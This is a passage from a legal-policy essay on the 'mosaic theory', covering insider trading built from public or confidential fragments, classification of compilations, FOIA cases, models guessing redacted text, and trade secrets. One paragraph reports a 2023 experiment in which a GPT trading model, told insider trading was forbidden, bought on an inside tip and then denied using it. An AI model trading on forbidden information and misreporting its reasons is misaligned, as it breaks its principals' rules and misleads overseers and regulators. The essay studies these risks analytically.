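The theory's best-known failure was the case of Raj Rajaratnam, the head of the Galleon hedge funds, whom the FBI arrested in October 2009. Prosecutors accused him of trading on tips from executives at companies including IBM and Intel, and of gaining or saving more than $49 million. He answered that the fragments he had heard were immaterial and that his funds outperformed because of better research. But Adam Smith, a former Galleon analyst, testified that Rajaratnam had stressed "getting the number", meaning learning revenue figures from insiders before their companies published them. Smith compared research to doing homework and getting the number to cheating on the test. The jury convicted Rajaratnam, and the judge sentenced him to eleven years in prison.

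Davidowitz, in *Abandoning the 'Mosaic Theory'*, concluded that analysts should stop relying on the mosaic theory because each condition for liability in *Dirks* is easy to meet. Nearly every employee of a public company has signed a confidentiality agreement, so an employee who talks to an analyst has probably broken a duty. Analysts study companies for a living and should know this. Courts accept very small benefits to the person who talks, including a better reputation or a friendship. The test of materiality is so vague that almost any detail might meet it. He proposed that analysts get company information only from investor-relations officers, whose job is to give it out.

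The New York Times columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin noted that one Gap manager's remark about sales is immaterial, but that somebody who asked at enough stores might end up with something close to a material figure. An AI agent could write to every manager in a chain in an afternoon. Regulation FD forbids a company to split a material fact into harmless pieces for an analyst. Here the analyst would cause the split by asking for one piece at a time from people who had promised not to talk. A court would have good reason to consider the pieces together.

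Davidowitz's argument does not show that the mosaic theory is unlawful. Rajaratnam's jury could convict him without rejecting the theory, because it only had to believe that he had bought whole revenue figures, which are material on their own. Davidowitz also cites the conviction of Rajat Gupta, a Goldman Sachs director who passed secrets to Rajaratnam, but he reports that Gupta's lawyers used a different defence, that the information might have come from another source. He concedes that analysts may still legally collect immaterial fragments from insiders. He does show that the practice is risky, because an analyst learns only afterwards whether a jury considers a fragment immaterial.

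His argument also covers only fragments from insiders. An analyst who works from public web pages has no informant who could have broken a duty, so the conditions in *Dirks* do not apply.

### Conclusions drawn wholly from public data

The investor cannot rely on the same reasoning in Europe. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone with inside information from trading on it, and defines inside information as precise, price-sensitive information about a company or its securities that nobody has made public. The definition doesn't require a breach of confidence. Taken literally, it would seem to cover an investor who had worked out the retailer's revenue independently.

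Under recital 28, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, research and estimates based on publicly available data should not count as inside information merely because they are valuable and unpublished. But if the market routinely expects somebody's research and prices respond when it appears, the research may be inside information until it is published. On this account, a private revenue estimate is not inside information, but a forecasting service's quarterly figures might be if thousands of investors awaited them. An employee who traded an hour before their release could then be breaking the law, even though every input was public.

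Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, apply recital 28 to AI, treating a system's inputs and outputs separately. If the inputs are all published information, they see no unfair advantage in reading it faster or more thoroughly than people can. They accept that a prediction only the system's user can see is nonpublic, and that it meets the definition of inside information if it is also precise and price-sensitive. But they argue that recital 28 exempts the prediction because its inputs were available to the public.

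Their examples include satellite pictures of supermarket car parks, which investors use to estimate sales, and the AI company Dataminr, which reportedly picked up the Volkswagen emissions scandal from Twitter three days before the market reacted. They extend the exemption to predictions about other investors, such as a forecast of what small shareholders will buy that is based on those shareholders' posts in stock forums. The exemption does not cover information that a system obtained by hacking.

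The UK markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reaches the same result more directly. Its *MAR 1.2 Market Abuse* lists indications that information is already public. They include publication through an official news service, inclusion in records open to public inspection, and general availability, even for a fee. Information also counts if it "is derived from information which has been made public", or if members of the public could observe it without infringing anyone's privacy, property or confidentiality. In the FCA's example, a passenger on a train passes a burning factory, calls a broker and sells shares in the factory's owner. The passenger has used public information, because anyone on the train could have seen the fire.

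Poelzig and Dittrich treat the model's revenue figure as nonpublic information with an exemption, whereas the FCA takes the fact that it derives from public information as a sign that it is public, even if only one person has ever seen it. The FCA's approach stretches the ordinary meaning of "public", but it spares the investor from having to justify using what looks like inside information. The British text is guidance and calls these factors indications, so a court could still find otherwise on unusual facts.

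### A model that only one fund can afford

Suppose one fund spends two billion dollars a year on computing. Its model reads the same web pages as everyone else and regularly estimates the retailer's revenue to within 1%. Other investors could in theory do the same, but none of them can match the fund's spending on computing.

The FCA guidance covers this case almost explicitly. Under it, it does not matter that only someone "with above average financial resources, expertise or competence" could have done the analysis. Poelzig and Dittrich take the same view of EU law. They acknowledge that processing large amounts of alternative data is expensive and that few investors can do it, but they hold that the exemption depends on whether the public may lawfully obtain the data, not on whether people can in practice. An American court would ask whether the fund had deceived anyone and would find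 that it had not.

The legal answer is therefore clear, but one of the reasons for it is weak in this case. Poelzig and Dittrich say that there is no unfair advantage because every investor can get the information through their own skill or by hiring qualified people. They add that commercial vendors sell such data to anyone. Neither point helps other investors much if nobody sells access to a comparable model. EU law also aims to put investors on an equal footing so that they trust the market. If people believed that one fund always knew the results a month early, they might avoid shares just as they would if they suspected the directors of cheating.

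The example of the burning factory is a better justification. Other investors were not on the train and could not have hired the passenger. The law still lets him trade because he learned of the fire honestly, and it also tolerates advantages that come from luck, wealth and intelligence. A legislature might decide that an advantage as large as the fund's was bad for markets, but it would then be regulating concentrated computing power, and calling the fund an insider would be a poor way to do that.

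The answer is less certain if the fund has exclusive data. Suppose it pays a satellite company not to sell pictures of the chain's car parks to anyone else. Anyone may still lawfully look at a car park, which helps the fund under the British guidance. But the pictures are no longer generally available, and the fund can't argue that the vendor will sell them to everybody. Recital 28 protects estimates based on publicly available data, and a regulator could reasonably argue that the pictures stopped being publicly available when the fund signed the contract.

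### What taints an inference

The Third Circuit's *SEC v. Bonan Huang, et al* (2017) comes closer than any of the mosaic cases to what a forecasting model does. Nan Huang, the co-defendant who appealed, was a data analyst at the bank Capital One. He ran thousands of searches of its database for cardholders' spending at more than 200 retail companies, combined the results with public figures, and made more than 2,000 trades. None of the retailers had given him any information. He admitted that the card data was nonpublic and that he had broken the bank's rules, so the main dispute at trial was whether the data was material.

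He conceded that knowing a company's total revenue in advance would be material. But he argued, plausibly, that nobody could work it out from Capital One's card data, which covered an average of only 2.4% of the retailers' sales.

An invented example shows why that is wrong. Suppose the bank's records and a retailer's published accounts look like this, in millions of dollars:

| Quarter | Spending on the bank's cards | Total revenue | Cards' share |
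|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.0 | 1,000 | 2.40% |
| Second | 25.3 | 1,050 | 2.41% |
| Third | 23.4 | 980 | 2.39% |
| Fourth | 28.8 | 1,200 | 2.40% |
| Just ended | 27.0 | not yet announced | unknown |

The cards' share of revenue hardly changes. If it is again about 2.40%, total revenue in the latest quarter must be about 27.0 divided by 0.024, or 1,125 million. Using the highest and lowest shares in the table still gives between 1,120 and 1,130 million. If Wall Street expects 1,080 million, the retailer is about to beat the forecast by roughly 4%, and its stock will probably rise.

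The calculation works because the share is stable, and its size hardly matters. If the share had varied between 2.2% and 2.6%, the same 27 million would imply a total from 1,038 to 1,227 million, and the analyst could not tell whether the company would beat the forecast. The SEC's expert, Stephen Graham, found a statistically significant relationship between card spending and total revenue for 132 of the 226 companies whose data Huang had compiled, so the data was apparently much less useful to Huang for the other 94.

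The jury found against Huang, and the Third Circuit upheld the verdict and an order to give up $4,403,545 in profits. The evidence was weaker than that outcome suggests. Card spending and revenue both rise at Christmas, so they can be correlated even if the card data doesn't show whether a company will beat its forecasts. Huang's expert testified that the data could not accurately predict changes in share prices, and the $4.4 million counted his winning trades without subtracting the losing ones. But the Third Circuit, as an appeal court, had to read the evidence in favour of the side that won at trial. It also pointed out that Huang had trusted the data enough to trade on it, with a return of 12,929% over three years. The court designated its opinion non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts.

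The two late products in the Bausch & Lomb case also made up about 2.4% of a quarter's sales, and Judge Ward found the information immaterial. But the delay affected only those products' sales, whereas Huang's 2.4% was a sample of all sales, which can be used to estimate the total.

Somebody could run Huang's calculation on card data from a vendor that had the right to sell it and get the same 1,125 million, and that would be ordinary alternative-data research. Huang's estimate was tainted because he took the card data from an employer who had trusted him with it. Combining the data with public accounts and adding his own considerable analysis did not change that. An AI agent with access to a bank's or law firm's files is in the same position when it adds one confidential number to a thousand public ones.

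One way to judge how much a confidential input matters is to run the model again without it. Suppose the web data alone gives the retailer's revenue as 1,090 million, give or take 60, and adding the card data changes this to 1,125 million, give or take 5. The card data has then made a vague estimate precise enough to trade on profitably, and a reasonable investor would certainly care about it. If the estimate barely moves, a defendant has a credible argument that the input was immaterial. Investigators could make this comparison much more easily with a saved model than with a human analyst, who cannot forget the confidential data.

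Huang's case also points to a difficulty for the mosaic theory. The Third Circuit measured the card data by what it revealed "in tandem with" public information, while Ward had asked what a piece would mean to an ordinary investor. As models get better at drawing conclusions from small pieces of information, more of those pieces become valuable in combination. Barry's deduction on July 10 depended on knowing that Liggett had never before published preliminary earnings, which any investor with a competent model could now check in seconds. If courts come to assume that the reasonable investor has such a model, less of what executives say will count as immaterial.

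### Trading "on the basis of" a secret

Suppose that on Monday a friend at the retailer improperly gives an investor a material, nonpublic tip that revenue will beat expectations. On Tuesday the investor asks a model about the company, and the model reads only public sources and recommends the shares. The investor buys on Wednesday and claims to have followed the model.

Since the 1990s American appeal courts have disagreed about whether that claim matters. Axelrod and Engelmyer trace the disagreement through three cases. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993) the Second Circuit held that the government need only prove "knowing possession", meaning that the defendant knew the inside information when trading. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998) the Eleventh Circuit required proof of "use", meaning that the information was a reason for the trade, but it let courts presume that an insider who had the information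 used it, unless the insider produced evidence to the contrary. The Ninth Circuit also required use in *United States v. Smith* (1998), a criminal case where the prosecution could not rely on the presumption.

The SEC tried to settle the matter in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, under which a trade is "on the basis of" information if the trader was aware of it. Some courts still require that the trader actually used the information, and the Supreme Court has never decided between the two standards. Axelrod and Engelmyer expect more courts to require use now that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes.

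Under knowing possession, the investor's conversation with the model on Tuesday is irrelevant because the investor still knew on Wednesday what the friend had said on Monday. Under the use standard, the conversation might create reasonable doubt, and Axelrod and Engelmyer think AI has its greatest effect here. A guilty trader could always run a few searches before buying, but a model will write a coherent, detailed case for the purchase within minutes.

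The defence is risky because the conversation leaves a record. A prosecutor can see whether the investor asked before or after the tip, whether the question was slanted, and whether the model recommended ten other companies whose shares the investor ignored. The prosecutor could also ask the model the same question about similar companies to see how readily it recommends any of them. An investor who had bought on the model's advice every month for two years would be much more convincing than one who first consulted it for this trade.

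A model can also generate the false explanation itself. Poelzig and Dittrich describe a 2023 laboratory experiment in which researchers set up a GPT model as a stock trader, told it that insider trading was forbidden, and then let it receive inside information about an imminent takeover. The model bought shares in the target. When the researchers questioned it, its reply denied any use of inside information and attributed the trade to public data. A firm that accepted such an explanation from its own system might repeat it to the SEC in good faith. Whether the law should treat the firm as knowing the information its system received is a separate problem.

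Manabat, writing in 2026, found no statute or SEC rule specifically about insider trading with AI, and the Skadden lawyers knew of no reported case. Investigators often work for years before they file anything, so the lack of a reported case is little evidence of what they are investigating now. If they bring a case, they will probably rely on the general fraud rule from 1942 and argue about where the model's inputs came from, as the SEC did with Huang's spreadsheets.

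## Classifying a compilation of unclassified facts

A file can reveal a military secret even if each page is harmless on its own. American officials have disagreed since at least the 1950s about whether to classify such files.

### What the executive order allows

US presidents set the rules for most classified information by executive order, currently Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

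To classify information under the ordinary standards, an authorized official must conclude that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans or the vulnerabilities of installations. The government must also own it, control it or have had it produced. On its face, this requirement excludes a folder that someone outside the government compiles from public web pages.

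Suppose a navy has two unclassified lists. One shows which model of pump each submarine carries, and the other shows the depth at which each model fails. Together they show how deep each submarine can safely dive. Neither list reveals that alone, and an enemy hunting submarines could use it, so an official could classify the combined list. The official could not classify a combination of the base's telephone directory and its bus timetable, because nobody could describe any damage from combining them. A folder in which one page already stated a submarine's depth limit would not qualify as a classified compilation either, because the official should have classified that page itself.

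Most people who mark documents as classified follow a classification guide, a list of decisions that senior officials have already made about what is secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), they normally mark compilations the same way, but if a compilation reveals something new that deserves protection, they must refer it to an official with original classification authority. A government contractor whose AI system produced the list of diving depths would have to protect the list and send it to the agency concerned, which would have 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

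The system therefore relies heavily on guide writers to foresee dangerous combinations. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million that only applied earlier ones, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A guide writer responsible for only 1,000 unclassified items would have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three to consider.

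Obama's order was still in force in August 2026, and the regulation on compilations was still in place that summer. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), Michael Thomas, the director of the office, which oversees the classification system, described the order as the source of the system's rules. President Trump had told agencies in 2025 to review their classification policies and report to the White House budget office, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation thought the results might inform a new order.

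### Quist's case against the practice

Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that officials should not classify a compilation if all its components are unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. An adversary can collect unprotected components independently, he reasoned, so classifying the government's compilation takes money and effort but keeps nothing from the adversary. Staff who see obviously unprotectable material marked secret will also take other markings less seriously.

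Quist based his rule on what classification officers call the keystone principle. Under it, the Department of Energy forbids its staff to divide classified information so that every component, including the context, is unclassified. Quist compares a secret to a photograph cut up into a jigsaw puzzle. If the whole picture is secret, at least one key piece must be too, or anybody could reassemble it. By this reasoning, when a compilation of unclassified items reveals a secret, at least one of the items should have been classified. The Defense Department had sometimes classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists revealed trends in secret research. Quist would instead have classified enough of the individual titles to hide those trends.

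In 1956 a Pentagon committee of retired senior officers, led by a former assistant defence secretary, had also criticised the classification of such compilations, citing it as an attempt "to do the impossible". Quist suspected that the department liked the practice partly because its officials marked documents paragraph by paragraph. An official who judges each paragraph alone will miss what two paragraphs reveal together, and then needs a theory of compilations to correct the error. The current order still requires officials to mark documents by portion.

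The keystone principle is sensible advice for writing classification guides, but it need not hold in every case. As with the two coins, there may be no piece that deserves protection on its own. The navy could protect its diving depths by classifying either list. It would presumably choose the table of pump failures, which a few engineers need, over the list of fitted pumps, which every mechanic needs. Those engineers would still lose convenient access to a document that is harmless by itself.

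The principle also works only if the government controls at least one necessary piece. In the submarine case, the tug operators and satellite companies publish what they like. Quist would say that the navy shouldn't try to classify what it can't protect, which is right about the clues but not about the navy's schedule. The clues may leave a reader only 45% sure that the submarine will sail on the 14th, and the schedule would confirm it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, which Quist quotes, recognises that such confirmation adds information. It generally treats compilations of unclassified information as unclassified, but the fact that a compilation is complete, or represents an official evaluation, may be secret.

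### Does zero damage add up to zero?

Quist also offered an arithmetical argument. The executive order of his time, like the current one, defined Confidential, Secret and Top Secret by increasing levels of damage. He put the damage from releasing one Confidential item at 1, a Secret item at 100 and a Top Secret item at 10,000. Releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so its value is zero, and the total for any number of unclassified items is also zero.

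That conclusion follows only if damage is additive. Releasing either the pump list or the failure table alone does no damage, but releasing both might do 100 units. Quist himself recognised that the damage from several releases can differ from the sum. He imagined 100 Confidential codes that all open the same computer system, and noted that releasing all of them would do little more harm than releasing one. The total damage in his example is much less than the sum, but it can also be much more, as with the pump list and the failure table.

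The zeros may also be small values rounded down. An official leaves an item unclassified when its release couldn't reasonably be expected to do damage, but the item might still help an enemy slightly. If each item's true value is 0.01, then 500 of them are worth 5, which is enough to make the collection Confidential.

In a footnote, Quist concedes another exception, which arises if officials have to weigh risks against benefits. Suppose ten reports all reveal that a certain weapon is unsafe. Each report creates a risk of 1, and telling the public about the weapon has a benefit of 3. An official looking at each report alone would publish it, but publishing all ten creates a risk of 10 and still has a benefit of only 3.

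Quist had a better answer to the pump example, because he set such cases aside at the start. He accepted that officials may classify an item because of its association with another. He objected to classifying a compilation merely because it is a compilation, and section 1.7(e) doesn't allow that either, since it requires the compilation to reveal an additional association or relationship. The remaining disagreement is about the two separate lists, which the order lets the navy leave on an open network while classifying the combined one. Quist would have thought this pointless, because anyone who found both lists could combine them again.

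The Navy sided with the order in July 2008. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Navy told its officials to consider compilations when updating their guides, because of the large volume of data on its networks and websites. The federation called classifying compilations disputed and open to misuse, since it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

### The missile silos

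In his endnotes, Quist raises a harder problem, which he credits to a 1982 article by E. Smith. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the full list of all 500 is classified, how should an official mark a list of 23 locations, or of 499?

Under the keystone principle the guidance is wrong, because some of the individual locations ought to be secret. The Atomic Energy Commission took a similar approach in 1959 to production and shipping records, each of which covered too little material to matter. It told officials to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble a revealing number of the rest. If an enemy could do serious harm with 100 silo locations, officials would have to classify at least 401 of the 500. The choice of silos would be arbitrary, and classifying a silo's location would achieve little if it stood beside a public road.

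Officials could instead limit the length of the list. Suppose an enemy would attack only if it expected at most ten silos to survive, and could destroy every silo it knew about. It would need 490 of the 500 locations, so a list of 23 would be harmless for this purpose and a list of 499 nearly as dangerous as the full one. The cutoff depends on the enemy's plans, which officials can only guess. But any rule that limits a danger that increases gradually, such as a speed limit, has to draw a somewhat arbitrary line.

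The more serious problem is that a limit on each list doesn't limit what one reader can collect. Two people could each request 250 locations and combine them. Quist found the same problem in a proposal to upgrade large collections of Confidential facts to Secret. On his scale, 100 Confidential facts would equal one Secret fact, so someone cleared only for Confidential could pass that threshold by reading one report with 60 facts and another with 50. He thought the rule was sound in theory but recommended against adopting it. To enforce a limit, officials would have to track everything they had released to anyone, much as a statistics office tracks its privacy budget.

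A reader may also need fewer locations than the limit assumes. If the air force had built the silos in a regular pattern, somebody with 300 locations might work out most of the others. Officials would then have to lower the limit as readers got better at inferring locations, and those already released would remain available.

### Does an AI system collect or contribute?

Quist's rule applies only if the compiler has added nothing substantive. He thought clerical staff could produce such a compilation, for example a map of land ownership from public records, a table of distances between cities or a list of report titles. A technical handbook is different because its editors use expert judgement to select reliable measurements. If a compiler has added expertise, officials should judge the addition like any other information and classify it if it is secret, either alone or in association with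 the rest.

An AI system does both kinds of work, often in one answer. An agent is collecting when it copies a name from a web page, but if it discards unreliable pages, it exercises judgement that Quist counts as substantive. A model that predicts a sailing date adds a statement found in none of its sources. By this test, most of the interesting things AI systems produce fall outside Quist's rule, and a government that owned or controlled the output could consider classifying it.

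But Quist also told officials considering a release to assume that the recipient is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related unclassified information. Such a reader can supply the expert judgement without help. If that reader could infer the secret from unclassified items, officials should have classified at least one of them, regardless of whether a clerk, an expert or a machine actually combined them. The distinction between collecting and contributing then matters only for things the reader could not supply, such as an unpublished measurement or the government's own confirmation. This seems the more consistent version of Quist's position, and it makes an AI system's expertise irrelevant to which items deserve protection.

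In 1991 nobody had read everything unclassified about submarines, so no real person met that description. Officials could often overlook a combination that only an ideal reader would notice, and no harm would follow. A model with a search tool is much closer to the ideal, and an enemy can run many copies of it. Quist's standard for officials is largely unchanged, but because of AI, falling short of it now has more serious consequences.

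AI has also weakened the case for an exception that Quist considered and rejected. Officials sometimes classify scientific data that an enemy could obtain by well-known methods, because publication would save the enemy a lot of work. A Manhattan Project guideline set the threshold at 15 person-years. The exception would extend the same protection to a compilation that took as much clerical work. Quist objected that scientific data takes expertise while clerical work does not, and that most courts refuse to protect labour alone under copyright or trade secret law. The comparison with copyright is unconvincing, because copyright rewards originality, whereas an enemy benefits from saving 15 person-years regardless of who would have done the work.

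There is now a better reason to reject the exception. Fifteen person-years is about 30,000 working hours, enough for a clerk reading one page a minute to read 1.8 million pages. A system reading 1,000 pages a minute would need 30 hours. If officials classified a compilation because of the labour needed to produce it, that justification would disappear once the enemy had the software.

### Four requests for lists

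American courts have considered compilations mainly in lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's Exemption 1 lets an agency withhold properly classified records, so a requester who wants an apparently harmless list may have to persuade a judge that the agency had no right to classify it. Quist discusses four such cases.

*Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976) concerned bulletins that listed technical reports on defence research. The department had published lists of the reports' unclassified titles for several years before it began classifying the lists, on the ground that they revealed the direction of research. A federal district court ordered it to release every unclassified entry. Since that covered all the titles, the department released the whole document, and the court never decided whether the department could classify the compilation.

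In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), the requester wanted the number and exact titles of two series of policy memoranda issued since Richard Nixon took office on January 20, 1969. The Council withheld even the unclassified titles. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, warned that the list would show other nations what concerned the United States and when. The district court let the Council withhold the list but did not rule out a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. The dates probably made the difference, because five memoranda about one country in the same month suggest that the president is worried about it, while a single memorandum reveals little. Quist counted the dates as substantive information that the compiler had added, so he found the result consistent with his rule.

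*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) fits the rule less well. A newspaper reporter asked for the Army's ratings of all 168 major combat units in four resource areas. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The district court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, partly because different people could request them one unit at a time. The Army answered that it would have noticed such a scheme early and refused the requests.

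The appeals court for the District of Columbia reversed the order. Three generals had sworn that the Army always considered the information classified, and the court deferred heavily to the Army's reading of its own regulation. According to a Justice Department summary, FOIA Update's *Significant New Decisions*, the court found the affidavits specific about the information and the damage. But immediately after refusing the request, the Army had rewritten its regulation so that even a single unit's ratings became Confidential. The keystone principle would have required this from the beginning, and the change suggests that the Army doubted whether its original position was secure.

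Quist maintains that *Taylor* doesn't contradict him, because the court accepted that the list had an "added factor" of sensitivity. Yet he finds that factor unconvincing himself. The generals argued that a reader could judge the Army's combat potential from the ratings, and Quist says that such a judgment is deduced from the items rather than added to them. If he is right, the court approved the kind of classification he opposed.

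A Quaker organisation later requested the research bulletins at issue in *Florence*, which led to the Third Circuit's decision in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987). According to Quist, the appeal court accepted the department's compilation theory but wanted more facts, including whether many of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue that public libraries carried. By the time the district court reconsidered the case, the department had replaced the bulletins with a less revealing publication, and the court refused to order the release of the old ones.

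The question about the library catalogue bears most directly on AI. If the entries were scattered through a public catalogue, the department gained only time by withholding the bulletins: however long a foreign reader needed to find the entries again, which in 1987 might have been weeks in a library.

### An argument that is hard to disprove

Agencies often make the mosaic argument about a single record without explaining what that record would help to reveal. Judges have accepted this reasoning in several kinds of cases.

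In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a former CIA officer wanted to publish material about the agency despite having signed a secrecy agreement. The appeals court wrote that something trivial to the uninformed may be important to a reader with "a broad view of the scene". *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) was a lawsuit by opponents of the Vietnam War who believed that the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. The court let the government refuse to say whether the agency had done so. It wrote that, partly because of computers, modern intelligence work was like constructing a mosaic from thousands of innocuous-looking pieces.

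The Supreme Court endorsed the idea for records requests in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, the agency's experiments on controlling human behaviour. The Court held that a separate statute gave the CIA's director broad power to protect intelligence sources, even those that supplied unclassified information. It suggested that a foreign government could learn something merely from finding out that the CIA subscribed to an obscure but publicly available technical journal. The journal contains no secrets, so the government would learn only what interests the agency.

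David Pozen complains that an agency's claims about what an enemy could piece together can be unfalsifiable. An agency might refuse to release the number of meals served at a base, saying that an enemy could combine it with other facts. It won't name those facts because doing so would help the enemy, so the requester can't prove that no enemy has them. The claim has some basis, since the number of meals does indicate the number of troops. But an agency could say much the same about almost any record, so the argument doesn't help a judge separate the dangerous records from the rest.

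Deference makes this worse, because when a judge defers to a prediction that nobody outside the agency can check, the agency effectively decides its own case. Judges do have some good reasons to defer. They know less than generals do about military intelligence, and they cannot undo a mistaken release, whereas an agency can release a wrongly withheld record later. But a judge who looked as closely as Pozen wanted could privately ask the agency to describe one damaging combination, identify which of its pieces are already public, and explain why an enemy needs the requested record to complete it.

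### Guessing behind the black boxes

Agencies often release documents with the secret passages blacked out. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) warned that language models might be good at guessing the hidden text. Klein, who favoured openness, had chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American surveillance programs. He pointed out that models learn by predicting text from its context, and a redacted document supplies the context for the missing words. A model might also pick up unconscious habits in how officials write about a particular program, or in how they redact documents about it.

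The length of a redaction box shows roughly how long the hidden text is, and sometimes the exact number of characters. Suppose the context leaves 40 equally likely names for a foreign city, so a random guess has a 2.5% chance of being right. If only five of the names fit the box, the chance rises to 20%. If another paragraph implies that the city is a port, and only two of the five are ports, it rises to 50%. No single clue has identified the city, but an intelligence service would now have only two to investigate.

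Klein thought most such guesses might be wrong, but that an enemy would still benefit from a few good ones because human analysts could investigate the promising ones further. An enemy could also train a model on stolen documents, earlier releases and its own intelligence. Pairs of documents, such as a redacted report and a fuller version released years later, would be especially valuable because they would supply the correct answers for training. Unlike Claude's answer about the elliptic-curve seeds, a guess about a redacted city usually can't be confirmed until somebody finds another source.

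Klein's article was a forecast and did not measure how often a model guesses correctly. He recommended that agencies measure this themselves by testing proposed releases against models before publication. He also described a Canadian practice of replacing the hidden words in new reports with a general phrase in square brackets, such as "specific activity". The length of the phrase reveals nothing about the original. Because the public sees an altered document, Klein wanted the court or oversight body that wrote the report to draft the phrases, rather than the agency with an interest in hiding the words.

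American agencies are also using AI to review and manage their own records. By 2024 the State Department had used it to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables, with models trained on human reviewers' past decisions. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes demonstrations of the CIA's tools for speeding up declassification, and tests on real government data at a research laboratory. In November 2026 the Defense Department was rolling out another system to manage its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

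The declassification board's report discusses AI as an aid to reviewers but does not discuss hostile models that guess at redactions. The two subjects are connected, because a model trained on past human decisions will probably learn to judge one document at a time, as most human reviewers did, and may also miss what documents reveal in combination. Agencies still need the help. Klein cites board figures that put the digital records in Barack Obama's presidential library at 250 terabytes, compared with 4 in Bill Clinton's.

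Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* summarises a graduate thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, who has proposed using AI to look for revealing combinations of data before a release. Simmons is concerned that requesters do not have to state their purpose, so somebody could obtain data through many separate requests and have a model combine it. The district court in *Taylor* made the same observation about people requesting one unit's ratings at a time, and an AI agent could now write all 168 requests in a few minutes.

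The tests that Klein and Simmons recommend could also address part of Pozen's complaint. An agency could test whether a model can work out the alleged secret from everything public on the subject, first with the disputed record and then without it, and show both results to a judge in private. If the model succeeds only with the record, the agency has concrete evidence of a mosaic. If it succeeds both times, withholding the record probably protects little. If it fails both times, the agency could still argue that an enemy has a better model or stolen files, but the judge would have reason to ask for details.

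### The cost in openness

If officials apply the keystone principle with an AI reader in mind, they will have to protect more of the pieces. The Pentagon's legislative proposal of June 25, 2026, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain national security information*, would make that much easier, though it does not mention AI or mosaics. It would let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is sensitive but not classified. The secretary would have to find that disclosure would reveal vulnerabilities whose exploitation would probably cause significant disruption or damage, and that the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh the harm. State and local governments holding such information could not release it either, even if their own laws required it.

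About 40 organisations and individuals objected in a letter to the House oversight committee, *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department’s proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026). They pointed out that the label covers safety reports on military housing and reviews of contractors' performance. They also argued that the department doesn't need the exemption, because it can already classify information whose release would endanger national defence.

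The executive order supports them on this point. Officials may classify a dangerous compilation under section 1.7(e). They may do so even after somebody has requested it, if a senior official takes part personally and considers each document separately. The proposal requires a written finding, which the public could request, but it would let the secretary withhold individual pieces without identifying any relationship between them. A secretary who accepted the reasoning for removing the weapons-testing reports could apply it to many pieces.

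The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press cites government figures showing that the department granted fewer than 17% of requests in full and took more than 260 days on average to answer complex ones. Some of what officials withheld was presumably secret or private, so the low rate of full release doesn't prove they were wrong to withhold it. But any new ground for refusal would add to an already long list.

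Wrongly withholding a record is also harder to detect than wrongly releasing one. If an enemy uses a released record, officials may eventually find out and change their practice. But nothing reveals the mistake when an agency withholds a record because of a mosaic that nobody could ever have assembled, and the people who would have used the record, such as a family in unsafe military housing, may not know that the record exists. Appeals are slow to correct such errors. In August 2026 the panel that hears final appeals over declassification had more than 1,200 cases waiting, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

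Klein took the threat from hostile models seriously but thought it would be deeply misguided to respond by dramatically reducing transparency. Intelligence agencies depend on public trust, and he doubted that summaries or a promise to publish only "politically significant" information would preserve it, because officials would be tempted to keep every doubtful case secret. His objection is stronger for records that have been public for years. Before officials reclassify information that they have declassified and released, they must determine that they can reasonably recover it, and for anything published online they must consider how often people have accessed and copied it. The Pentagon did not have to determine this when it removed the links to its weapons-testing reports, because the reports were unclassified.

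## Working out a secret independently of its owner

The rules on compilations cover the government's own papers, and in the submarine case nobody has accessed them. Trade-secret law would generally let the person who asked the model keep and use its answer. American espionage law probably would too in peacetime, unless the person meant the answer to help a foreign country. If the answer concerned the design of a nuclear weapon, American law would treat it as secret from the moment it existed. Norway convicted two researchers who pieced together a military secret largely from open sources.

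### Secret combinations of public parts

After an antitrust case, an American court ordered the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) to license its process for making polyethylene. One licensee, which later merged into National Distillers, received ICI's technical manual and promised to keep it confidential. In 1963 National agreed to supply a Japanese company with the know-how for a polyethylene plant, for about $6 million, and ICI sued.

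In *Imperial Chemical Industries Limited v. National Distillers and Chemical Corporation*, Anderson (1965) held for the Second Circuit that a combination can be a trade secret even if each part is public. The case concerned a reactor with nine main features, eight of them generally known. Anderson rejected National's claim that it was free to disclose the whole design. No publication explained how the reactor's parts fitted together, and the trial court had found that anyone starting from the literature would need vast research and a long period of trial and error. Anderson also wondered why a Japanese company would pay $6 million for something it could find in a technical library.

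The rule resembles the one for classified compilations, and Quist cited it to support his view. He pointed out that courts protect a combination only if it is unique, so a list of common workshop practices doesn't qualify unless somebody has added insight.

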